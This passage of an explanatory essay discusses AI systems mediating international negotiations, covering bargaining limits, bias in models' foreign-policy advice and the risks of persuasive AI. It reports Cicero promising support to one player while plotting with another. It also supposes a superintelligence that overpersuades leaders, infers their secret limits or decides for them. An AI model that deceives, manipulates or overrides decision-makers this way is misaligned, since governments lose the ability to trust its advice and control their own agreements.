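Suppose drug companies would give up at most 20 percent of their vaccines, poorer countries would accept as little as 10 percent, and neither side has told the other its limit. A mediator that knew both limits could propose 15 percent. If the companies' limit were 5 percent, no deal would be possible unless somebody added another benefit or changed what one side wanted.

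Mediators also have trouble learning the two sides' real limits, because each gains by exaggerating. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In a standard example, a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an object, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A deal would benefit both in half of all cases. But if both can walk away and no outsider adds money, the best possible mediator can achieve a deal in only 28 percent of cases. Those deals still capture 84 percent of the possible gains, because most of the missed deals would have brought only small gains.

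This limit comes from the two sides' incentives, so a more intelligent mediator cannot remove it while relying on what they choose to reveal. Real negotiators probably fall far short of the best possible result, so AI could still help. A superintelligence might do better by inferring each government's secret negotiating limits from other evidence, but a government that suspected this would have good reason to exclude it from the negotiations.

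### Trusting the advice

The Habermas Machine required little trust because participants could read each statement and reject it. Trust matters more when a government cannot check a model's advice, such as a prediction that a rival will keep its promises for twenty years.

Such advice could be biased without anyone intending it. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Newer models may differ, but governments would still need to test them for such bias before using them. Each side could also have its own model check the mediator's proposals, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

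A system could also be too persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Cicero's designers tried to make it honest, but other researchers found games in which it promised to support one player while plotting with another.

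These problems would be worse with a superintelligence. If it could persuade leaders to sign almost anything, their signatures would no longer be good evidence that a treaty served their countries. It might also end a deadlock by deciding for governments, but then its goals would matter more than its skill as a mediator. Governments would also have to trust whoever built it, and for many of them that would be a rival.
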